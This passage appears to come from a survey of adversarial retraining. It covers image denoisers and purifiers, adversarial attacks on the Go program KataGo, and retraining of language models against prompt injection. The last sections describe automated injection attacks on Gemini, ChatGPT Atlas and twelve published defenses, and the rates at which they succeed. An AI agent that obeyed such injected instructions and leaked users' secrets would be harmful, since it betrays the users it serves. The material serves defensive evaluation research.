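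Part of the damage came from moving the denoisers to a new classifier. Zhou and colleagues had trained them with a different classifier, which was itself trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. With that classifier, accuracy under PGD was 34.94% for APE-G, 24.28% for NRP and 13.84% for HGD. But the denoisers also lowered the TRADES classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 44.10% without a denoiser to between 16.35% and 18.51% with one.

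These numbers are worse than they may look, because a denoiser that copied its input unchanged would keep the classifier's full robust accuracy. An undefended classifier has robust accuracy close to zero, so almost any denoiser looks like an improvement. A robust classifier is a stricter test because a denoiser can also lower its robust accuracy.

To see how a denoiser can do harm, suppose that it leaves clean images alone, so that $P(x) = x$, and that it never magnifies a change by more than a factor $K$. Then for any perturbation $r$ within the budget $\epsilon$,

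$$\|P(x+r) - x\|_\infty \leq K\epsilon$$

If $K$ is at most 1, the classifier only receives images within the budget it was trained for, so the denoiser can't make it less robust. If $K$ is larger, the attacker can use the denoiser to push the image outside that budget.

Zhou and colleagues measured something close to this. After an attack through the whole model, the perturbed images were an average $\ell_1$ distance of 7.51 from the originals. Denoising increased that average to 18.68, about two and a half times as far. The paper doesn't give the unit, but an average change of 7.51 brightness levels per color value would fit a limit of 8. If that is the unit, the average change after denoising was more than twice the largest change the classifier had trained on.

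### Two proposed causes

The first cause Zhou and colleagues propose is that the training perturbations are fixed, so they don't expose new weaknesses that appear as the denoiser's weights change.

To test this, they retrained APE-G and HGD on perturbations computed through both the denoiser and the classifier, keeping each method's original loss. Robust accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of the classifier alone. Static perturbations therefore explain only part of the harm.

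They blame the rest on the loss, which rewards the denoiser for removing perturbations but doesn't directly penalize it for being easy to manipulate. Their evidence is the 18.68 figure. The two causes overlap, because a defender who minimized the classification loss on the worst current perturbation, as in the min-max objective, would address both. But the retraining test partly separates them, because it changes the perturbations and not the loss.

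Several members of the same group had encountered the problem shortly before. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a denoiser to discard whatever distinguishes one type of attack from another. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, oblivious targeted PGD caused 1.29% error, but targeted PGD computed through the denoiser caused 58.52%. Perturbations computed through two other denoisers caused 1.49% and 2.56%, so on MNIST the attacker needed to know which denoiser was in use.

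They also tried BPDA, which produced only 24.65% error even though it was untargeted and therefore had an easier task than the targeted attack. BPDA treated the denoiser as the identity, which evidently discarded much of what the attacker could exploit. Their CIFAR-10 result, 60.47% error under BPDA, is probably too favorable to the defense for the same reason. For future work, they suggested exposing the denoiser to attacks on itself during training, and joint adversarial training is a version of that idea.

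### Joint adversarial training

Joint Adversarial Training based Pre-processing (JATP) computes new perturbations in every training step. The attack doesn't use the correct label. It tries to change the classifier's internal activations as much as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; d\big(h(P(x')),\, h(P(x))\big)$$

Here $h(z)$ is the output of one of the classifier's middle layers for image $z$, and $d$ is a distance. This is a secondary attack because it is computed through $P$. Zhou and colleagues avoid using labels because an attack that raises the classification loss can leave traces of the correct label in the perturbation. A defense can learn to use those traces, so that it appears robust to the training attack but is vulnerable to others.

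The loss has three terms:

$$L = \ell_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\big(1 - p_y(P(x))\big)\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(P(x^*)),\, h(P(x))\big) + \beta\,\|P(x^*) - x\|_2$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$ for image $z$, $y$ is the correct class and MSE is the mean squared difference. They set $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 3.

The classification term adds a penalty for the strongest wrong class to the usual cross-entropy:

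$$\ell_{\text{class}} = -\log p_y(P(x^*)) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(P(x^*))\Big)$$

Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.5. If a single wrong class has 0.4, the loss is about 1.20. If five wrong classes have 0.1 each, the loss is about 0.80. Ordinary cross-entropy would be 0.69 in both cases, although the image in the first case is much closer to being misclassified.

The middle term pulls the activations for the clean and perturbed images together. Its weight depends on the probability the model gives the correct class on the clean image. At a probability of 0.9, the weight is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and at 0.2 it is 4. Training therefore concentrates on images that the model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, without any attack.

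The last term keeps the denoised image close to the original. Without it, the denoiser could learn to add patterns that only one classifier can use. When Zhou and colleagues removed this term, the main effect was worse performance with other classifiers. Removing either of the other two terms substantially lowered robust accuracy.

Training changes only the denoiser's weights. The classifier stays fixed but passes gradients back to the denoiser. The attack maximizes a distance between activations while the defender minimizes a different quantity, so the procedure is not quite min-max training, and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply even in an idealized version. One advantage of this mismatch is that the test attacks, which raise the classification loss, differ from the training attack, so the results don't just measure resistance to the training attack.

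### Back to where the classifier started

The classifier trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 41.65% accuracy under PGD with the JATP denoiser, far higher than with HGD (7.86%) but lower than with no denoiser (43.29%).

Zhou and colleagues also trained a denoiser and a classifier together, updating the weights of both. They then tested the denoiser with the same separately trained classifiers as before. This version reached 43.89%, slightly above the classifier alone. The figure doesn't show how robust the jointly trained pair was, because the test didn't use the jointly trained classifier.

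The small gain also disappears under a second attack, PGD with the DLR loss, which is based on the gaps between the classifier's scores. The classifier's accuracy under this attack was 43.27% alone and 42.99% with the jointly trained denoiser. The table therefore lists the lower of the two attacks' results for each combination. MMA and MART are two more variants of adversarial training.

| Classifier's training | No denoiser | JATP denoiser | Denoiser trained jointly with another classifier |
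|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 43.27% | 41.65% | 42.99% |
| MMA | 42.60% | 40.89% | 41.64% |
| MART | 44.90% | 43.29% | 45.00% |

The JATP denoiser lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 to 1.7 points on all three classifiers and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The jointly trained denoiser made even less difference.

One argument for retraining a preprocessor is that the defender can train it once and then use it to protect many classifiers. JATP carries over to new classifiers with little loss. But all the classifiers in this comparison had already been adversarially trained, so reusing the preprocessor did not spare the defender from training each of them that way.

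### An inconsistency in the AutoAttack results

The results on the TRADES classifier are a reason to be cautious about the evaluation. All the attacks in the table use the same budget and go through the denoiser.

| Denoiser | PGD | PGD with DLR loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-G | 34.94% | 33.11% | 16.35% |
| HGD | 13.84% | 12.66% | 17.36% |
| NRP | 24.28% | 22.94% | 18.51% |
| JATP | 46.14% | 43.54% | 43.25% |

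AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds, so it should normally leave a defense with lower accuracy than PGD does. But HGD's accuracy was 3.5 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and 4.7 points higher than under PGD with the DLR loss. AutoAttack must therefore have missed perturbations that plain PGD found. Random variation is an unlikely explanation because HGD isn't a random defense and the standard deviations are below 0.1 points. The cause could be the settings or how AutoAttack's gradients behaved inside HGD, but the published numbers don't show which.

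For APE-G, PGD was instead the weaker attack. It left 34.94% accuracy, while AutoAttack left less than half of that. The lowest accuracies for the three denoisers are all between 12% and 19%, although APE-G looks much less harmful than the other two when judged by PGD alone.

The comparison across classifiers doesn't include AutoAttack, so the 27.35% for APE-G is probably too high, and APE-G probably did more harm than reported. The JATP figures are more trustworthy because the three attacks give results within three points of each other, and the lowest, 43.25%, is close to the 44.10% for the TRADES classifier alone. A combined attack that keeps the worst result for each image would have been a better test of all four denoisers.

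### Four defenses retrained on their own attacks

Other researchers have retrained different kinds of preprocessing on attacks computed through the defended model. The table compares four such defenses on CIFAR-10. The last column gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy for an adversarially trained classifier without preprocessing, as reported in the paper on each defense.

| Defense | What the defender trains | Training attack | Test attack | Clean | Robust | Classifier alone |
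|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JATP | Denoiser | Feature-space attack | 40-step PGD | 83.65% | 41.65% | 82.38%, 43.29% |
| AdvAE | Autoencoder | 10-step PGD | 10-step PGD | 63.5% | 43.6% | 71.1%, 48.2% |
| AdvRT | Classifier behind random transformations | 50-step low-variance attack | Same type of attack | 80.69% | 41.30% | 81.90%, 45.30% |
| AToP | Generative purifier | FGSM | AutoAttack with EOT | 90.62% | 72.85% | 87.50%, 65.24% |

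The budget is 8/255 in every row, assuming that AdvAE's PGD attack had the same budget as the paper's one-step attack. The rows use different classifiers and attacks, so the useful comparison is within each row. In the first three rows, the defender would have achieved higher robust accuracy by training the classifier and leaving out the preprocessing. AToP is the exception, and it was also trained and tested with the weakest combination of attacks.

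### An autoencoder in front of an ordinary classifier

AdvAE comes from Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*. Their classifier had ordinary training only, so all the robustness had to come from the autoencoder. They froze the classifier and trained the autoencoder on the min-max objective, with an extra term for reproducing clean images:

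$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(T(P_\phi(x+r)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(P_\phi(x),\, x\big)\right]$$

$\phi$ stands for the autoencoder's weights, and $D$ measures how far the output is from the clean input. They found that the first term alone could lower clean accuracy, and set $\lambda$ to 1 on CIFAR-10 and to 0 on MNIST, where the extra term wasn't needed.

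This experiment, which Gu and Rigazio did not run, shows that an autoencoder can learn some robustness if it trains on the right perturbations. In the same test, with the same ordinary classifier behind each defense, accuracy under PGD was 43.6% for AdvAE and 9.7% for HGD. The two designs are similar, since AdvAE borrows HGD's use of a network with shortcut connections that preserve fine detail. The main difference is that HGD trained on perturbations computed once in advance.

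But AdvAE lowered clean accuracy by about 26 points, from the undefended classifier's 89.2%. Adversarial training of the classifier lowered it by 18 points and gave 4.6 points higher robust accuracy. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 images in a single run, so the difference in robust accuracy is somewhat uncertain. The difference in clean accuracy is larger, about 8 points, and also favors adversarial training.

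AdvAE's accuracy under oblivious PGD was 62.8%, almost the same as on clean images. The autoencoder had learned to remove oblivious perturbations nearly perfectly, but the defended model still lost 20 points to a secondary attack. A test that used only oblivious perturbations would have measured only the damage the autoencoder did to clean images.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, AdvAE kept 94.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 97.2% for an adversarially trained classifier and 1.3% for HGD. Li and colleagues also report 82.7% under an attack that minimizes the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation without a fixed limit. That figure is suspect, because an attack without a limit should always succeed. The same attack left the adversarially trained classifier with 93.0% accuracy, so it was failing against both. On CIFAR-10, it reduced both to nearly 0%, from which Li and colleagues conclude that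 adversarial training gives no protection against $\ell_2$ attacks there. Because the attack had no limit, they would have had to report how large the perturbations were to support that conclusion.

Li and colleagues also moved the MNIST autoencoder to other classifiers and attacked each new pair with PGD. Accuracy was between 88.2% and 90.9% on three other convolutional networks, but 71.8% on a network with no convolutional layers. When they trained the autoencoder with three convolutional networks at once, accuracy on the non-convolutional network rose to 85.4%. This suggests that the autoencoder was producing digits that many classifiers can classify correctly. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10. Similar results there would have made a stronger case for a reusable defense than JATP, because these classifiers had no adversarial training of their own.

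### Retraining behind random transformations

A rotation or a blur has no weights to train, but Sitawarin and colleagues could still adapt their random-transformation defense to attacks by changing how often and how strongly it applies each transformation, or by training the classifier that receives the transformed images.

They tuned the transformations with Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Each trial trained a network behind one setting of the transformations and then measured its accuracy under their new attack. The 33 transformations had up to 66 values to tune, and each trial took a lot of computation, so they shortened both the training and the attack. The search therefore chose the setting that did best against a weaker version of the attack, and the full attack then broke the resulting defense on Imagenette.

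Next, they trained the classifier on perturbations from that attack, computed through the transformations, and called the result AdvRT. The training attack used 50 steps per image, five times the usual number.

| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| AdvRT | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
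| Adversarial training alone | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES alone | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

The perturbation budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Retraining helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette, a difference the paper's abstract omits when it reports a large robustness gain. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the Imagenette result to the training attack, which needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength on that dataset. The 50 steps used in training therefore produce perturbations much weaker than those the classifier will face. They think training with a thousand steps might work but didn't have the compute to try it.

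Their other results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, plain EOT came within four points of the new attack, so effective perturbations seem to be easier to find there. On Imagenette, adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy from 95.41% to 78.25%, while retraining behind the transformations lowered it by only 0.2 points, as one would expect if the training perturbations were too weak to change the classifier much.

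On CIFAR-10, AdvRT was still 4 to 6 points less robust than a classifier trained without the transformations, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower. ME-Net showed the same pattern when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it. In both cases the defense's randomness interfered with the attack used in training, and it is hard to know how much of the gap a better training attack would close.

### Fine-tuning a generative purifier

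Adversarial Training on Purification, or AToP (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), is the only one of the four defenses with a reported advantage over adversarial training. It starts with a generative model that can fill in missing parts of an image. The defense damages the incoming image at random, restores it with the model, and passes the result to a frozen classifier.

They tried three kinds of damage. The simplest hides random square patches. The second, which produced the best results, adds Gaussian noise and then hides patches. The third repeats this with several masks until the model has redrawn every pixel, which removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

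Fine-tuning adds the classification loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the purifier's original training loss. The original loss rewards realistic images that stay close to the input. In the published formula, that input is the perturbed image, so the purifier can keep parts of the perturbation as long as the classifier still gives the correct label. The training perturbations come from FGSM, the one-step attack.

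Under AutoAttack with EOT, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the purifier in the comparison table from 59.57% to 72.85%, and that of another purifier, built on an autoencoder, from 44.73% to 59.18%. Lin and colleagues tested 512 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the improvements are much too large to be due to chance.

The more serious doubt is about the attack. AutoAttack normally stops attacking an image after the first error, which may be due to chance if the defense is random. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on their random transformations. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack with EOT left 61.13% accuracy, 27 points more than plain PGD with EOT did. On Imagenette, it left 85.46%, and its special mode for random defenses left 88.62%, almost the same as with no attack.

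AToP's masks and noise are different transformations, so the error may not be as large. But Lin and colleagues compare AToP with DiffPure's original AutoAttack result, which better attacks have lowered considerably, so AToP's two-point lead is weak evidence of its real robustness. Its lead over adversarially trained classifiers is also weak evidence, because AutoAttack measures their robustness much more reliably than AToP's.

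Lin and colleagues ran further tests on a smaller classifier, using BPDA with the identity and EOT. Some of these attacks were clearly weak. With noise and masks but no fine-tuning, one-step FGSM left 55.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1,000-step PGD left 67.97%, although the longer attack should do at least as well as the single step. The identity is a poor substitute for a purifier that redraws masked patches, because the redrawn pixels depend on their surroundings and not on their own previous values.

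With masks alone, fine-tuning the purifier on FGSM raised accuracy under that attack from 16.60% to 91.99%, close to the clean accuracy of 93.36%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD, a longer attack, rose from 0% to 36.72%. Inception v3 showed the same gap between one-step and longer attacks after one-step training, although fine-tuning the purifier also improved resistance to the longer attack.

A test with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, again on the smaller classifier with noise and masks, suggests that part of the gain has another source.

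| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD with EOT | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 84.18% | 63.09% | 75% |
| After fine-tuning | 90.04% | 68.75% | 76% |

Fine-tuning raised both accuracies by almost the same amount. The original purifier was trained without feedback from the classifier, and its restored images were sometimes hard to classify even without an attack. Fine-tuning fixed this problem, and that improvement alone could explain most of the gain in this test. It can't explain all of AToP's results, because Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images gave the best clean accuracy and fine-tuning on perturbed images gave the best robust accuracy.

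The best argument given for training a purifier is that it may handle kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. A classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had 49.0% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but 19.2% under an $\ell_2$ attack and 4.8% under one that warps the image instead of changing its brightness. AToP, which trains a purifier, had 71.2%, 73.4% and 56.4% under the same three attacks. The classifier's low accuracies are reliable, but AToP's higher ones may only reflect attacks that were too weak.

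Lin and colleagues first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model in the same way but gave up because it was too slow. Generating 1,000 purified images and training on them took 144 minutes, about 140 times as long as the 62 seconds needed with the model they used instead.

### Teaching a diffusion model about perturbations

*ADBM* adapts a diffusion model by changing what it learns to undo. The noise DiffPure adds hides a perturbation but doesn't remove it. With the usual setting for CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8 brightness levels is still about 7.6 levels after noising. A network trained only on clean images hasn't learned to distinguish what remains from the rest of the picture.

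*ADBM* instead trains the network to turn noised perturbed images into clean ones, so it learns to remove the remaining perturbation. The defender can also add less noise, because clean and perturbed images no longer have to look as similar once noised. *ADBM* reports higher robustness than DiffPure under adaptive attacks, and much higher robustness than adversarially trained classifiers against types of attack they hadn't seen. Its attacks deserve more confidence than AToP's, since the same paper lowered DiffPure's accuracy to about 42%. Still, ADBM changes the purifier, so an attack that works well on DiffPure may not be the best one for ADBM.

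Static perturbations also remain a problem with the new training target. The defender would still need to compute new perturbations as the weights change, and each would require a gradient through the denoising chain.

### Optimizing at prediction time

A defender can also leave the weights alone and do the extra work on each incoming image. Hoang and colleagues train their purifier, PurSAMERE, only on ordinary images with noise added, and never on attacks. The min-max problem appears when the purifier processes an image $x_{\text{in}}$:

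$$x_{\text{out}} = \arg\min_{\|x - x_{\text{in}}\|_2 \leq \rho_1} \; \max_{\|e\|_2 \leq \rho_2} \; R(x + e)$$

Here $R$ is the average error when a network adds noise to an image and reconstructs it, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ limit how far the two searches can go. $R$ tends to be low for typical images and higher for perturbed ones. The inner maximum makes the purifier avoid points where $R$ is low only by accident, for instance because of a flaw in the network.

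A theorem shows that, under assumptions about the network, the result approaches a local peak in the density of natural images as the noise shrinks. If every image near a peak moves to that peak, a small perturbation doesn't change what the classifier receives. An attacker has to push the image far enough to reach a different peak, or exploit errors in the search. The theorem concerns how probable the image is and doesn't guarantee that the classifier labels the peak correctly.

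PurSAMERE's fixed noise would help a defender retraining on secondary attacks, since noisy gradients made training so difficult for Sitawarin and colleagues. But computing each training perturbation would require going through the whole search, including its second derivatives.

Croce and colleagues' discouraging results for defenses that optimize at prediction time predate PurSAMERE, so they don't show whether it works. But some of those defenses weakened the model behind them, as did the denoisers trained on oblivious perturbations. Evaluators should therefore also test a purifier like PurSAMERE in front of a robust classifier, and compare the result with that classifier's accuracy without the purifier.

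## Repeated rounds in Go programs and language models

The retraining loop does not require images or gradients. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran it for nine rounds on KataGo, then the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. They expected Go to favor the defender because KataGo plays far better than people do and an attacker can make only legal moves. Resisting attacks is also part of playing well, so robustness should not require giving up ordinary skill. The final program won nearly all its games against the attackers it had trained on, but a newly trained attacker still beat it in more than half of their games.

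### Training an attacker against a fixed program

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and more visits make the program stronger but slower. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits per move.

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network to beat KataGo. Their attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. While searching, it can query KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it has no access to the weights or gradients, so the attack is gray-box. The frozen copy starts with very little search and gets more once the attacker wins often enough.

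The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. People call this the cyclic attack, and a novice can learn to defend against it.

### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but the attacks worked again when researchers fine-tuned new attackers against the retrained versions. The table gives the win rates of cyclic attackers trained against each version. Wang's group trained the first two, and Tseng's group trained the others.

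| KataGo version | New attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | New attacker's wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% | not given |
| May 2023 | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The attackers differ in quality, so the rise after May 2023 doesn't mean that retraining made KataGo more vulnerable. At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained on the May 2024 version won 35% of its games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained on the December 2023 version won 27%. The 27% was therefore partly due to a weak attack.

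In February 2024, the developer added positions from the December attacker to KataGo's training. By May, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But when Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier attacker for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, it won 75% of its games.

They found a second weakness by training a new attacker from an early version of the original that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. After the February retraining, it won none of 200 games.

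### Nine rounds

KataGo's developer wanted to keep the program strong in normal play, so only a tiny share of its training dealt with attacks. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness more weight in their own rounds of training, which started from the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's win rate stopped improving, they fine-tuned the attacker against the new version of KataGo.

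KataGo's training data included games from all earlier rounds, much like average training on a growing pool. With a moderate amount of search, each version usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, so unlike the defender in the channel game, KataGo didn't forget old defenses. It also learned each new defense quickly and soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on.

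Tseng and colleagues tested the final version against a ninth-round attacker, which it had not trained on. This attacker, fine-tuned from the eighth, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. They also trained two attackers without access to the intermediate versions, as an outsider would have to. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Retraining had therefore made it harder to find an attack that works against a deep search, but the ninth-round attacker's wins show that such attacks still existed.

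The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions they were trained on, which would have made those versions look robust if the researchers had stopped there. But the ninth-round attacker beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little.

All nine attackers used a cyclic attack, but they differed in where they formed the ring, how large it was and what the group inside it looked like. A person would see these as variations on one trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others. KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning the general rule. Repeated retraining failed even though the attackers never needed a fundamentally new idea, which is more discouraging than if they had needed one each time.

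The type of neural network doesn't seem to cause the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may rarely face positions it misjudges. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but they didn't test this.

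The final version was also weaker at Go than the June 2022 network it was meant to improve on, losing 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

### What each side spent

Tseng and colleagues report that training the ninth-round attacker took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the 28,296 GPU-days used to train the program it beat. The larger figure includes 21,681 GPU-days for the original KataGo and about 6,300 for the original attacker and its first eight successors, so little of it was spent on defense.

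Over nine rounds, retraining the defender to repair known weaknesses took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the last round, the defender used 85 GPU-days and the attacker 1,005.

This only partly helps the defender, who needs computation both to find each attack and to train on it, while an outside attacker needs just one attack that works. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favors attackers, but they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They recommend looking for attack methods that need less computation, so that a defender can train on a wider variety of attacks.

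*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggested that much more retraining might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Another year of retraining did not achieve this, but the developer used well under 1% of the training games for that purpose.

### From perturbations to prompts

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user tries to get around the developer's restrictions. Developers retrain models against both. Here too, the attacker can adapt to the retrained model, so old attacks are a poor test of it.

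An image attacker has to keep changes to the image within a norm bound, but no comparable limit applies to the meaning of a text, and an injected instruction can look like an ordinary office memo. Since evaluators can't report accuracy within a bound for text attacks, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants, and limit the number of queries or the amount of computation.

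Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a small step along a gradient. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable and recommends searching for text directly, either with another language model or with people. This also makes defense harder, because min-max training has no equivalent of PGD to find strong attacks on language models quickly and reliably.

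### Gemini before and after fine-tuning

Google DeepMind tested its own model in Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In each test, a conversation contains an invented secret, such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of an email or calendar event that contains the attacker's text, and the attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the secret to the attacker. The attacker has to find one text that works in many unseen conversations, so the text is the counterpart of a universal perturbation.

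Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks. In TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising texts, using only Gemini's outputs. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, based on how likely Gemini is to comply. Beam Search adds random text fragments and keeps those that make compliance more likely. Creating a highly effective text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

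They then used these methods to seed a fourth, which produced thousands of successful attacks. They paired the attacks with responses that carry out the user's request and ignore the injected one, then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the pairs and also trained it with reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

Their first test reused 1,799 prompts with attacks optimized for Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then computed new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates for attacks computed on the model being tested, with a passport number as the secret.

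| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues describe as an average reduction of about 47%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing with only the old attacks would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

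The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 is a newer and more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability may have made it easier to attack with natural language, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's instructions. If so, fine-tuning helped more than the table shows.

A simple instruction did better than fine-tuning in the calendar test. With a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust. The low rates may partly reflect a weak attack. Shi and colleagues tested eight added defenses, including this one, with three attacks each on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 cases,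 an attack computed with the defense in place did worse than the same type of attack computed without it. They suspect that something similar to gradient masking is the cause.

### OpenAI's repeated cycles

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop for hardening an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to find injections. This attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first.

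When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent on it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. By December 2025, it had given all users of the browser an agent retrained this way. The post doesn't give success rates before or after retraining, so it doesn't show how well the process works. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

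In a later cycle, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red, which could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the new model is highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. These attacks are a harder test than stored texts because GPT-Red can write new ones. But the same attacker supplied the training data, as when KataGo is tested against the previous round's attacker.

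In August 2026, OpenAI published attack success rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat succeeded against Sol. Attacks hidden in outside content, which matter more for agents, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These rates are averages over attempts, and an attacker who could make 18 independent attempts at 3.77% each would have about even odds of succeeding at least once.

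### Twelve defenses attacked again

Google and OpenAI reported the Gemini and GPT-5.6 figures themselves. Nasr and colleagues provide a more independent check, though their team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defenses, most of them designed by others, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For the majority of the twelve, the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

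Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against some defenses and an evolutionary search against others. In the search, a language model rewrites the best texts found so far, with up to 800 queries to the defended system. They also tried a gradient attack on one defense and held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the twelve defenses retrain the language model itself on attack data. Circuit Breakers is meant to prevent jailbreaks, and the attack on it succeeded in every test. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to prevent prompt injection. The attack on StruQ also succeeded in every test, and the attack on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% when its designers tested it on a fixed set of attacks.

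Four other defenses leave the model unchanged and add a filter, usually a small classifier trained to recognize injections. The table compares these filters with MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. "Fixed attack" is a standard injection template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed |
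|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defense | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign, retrained from Llama-3.3 70B | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

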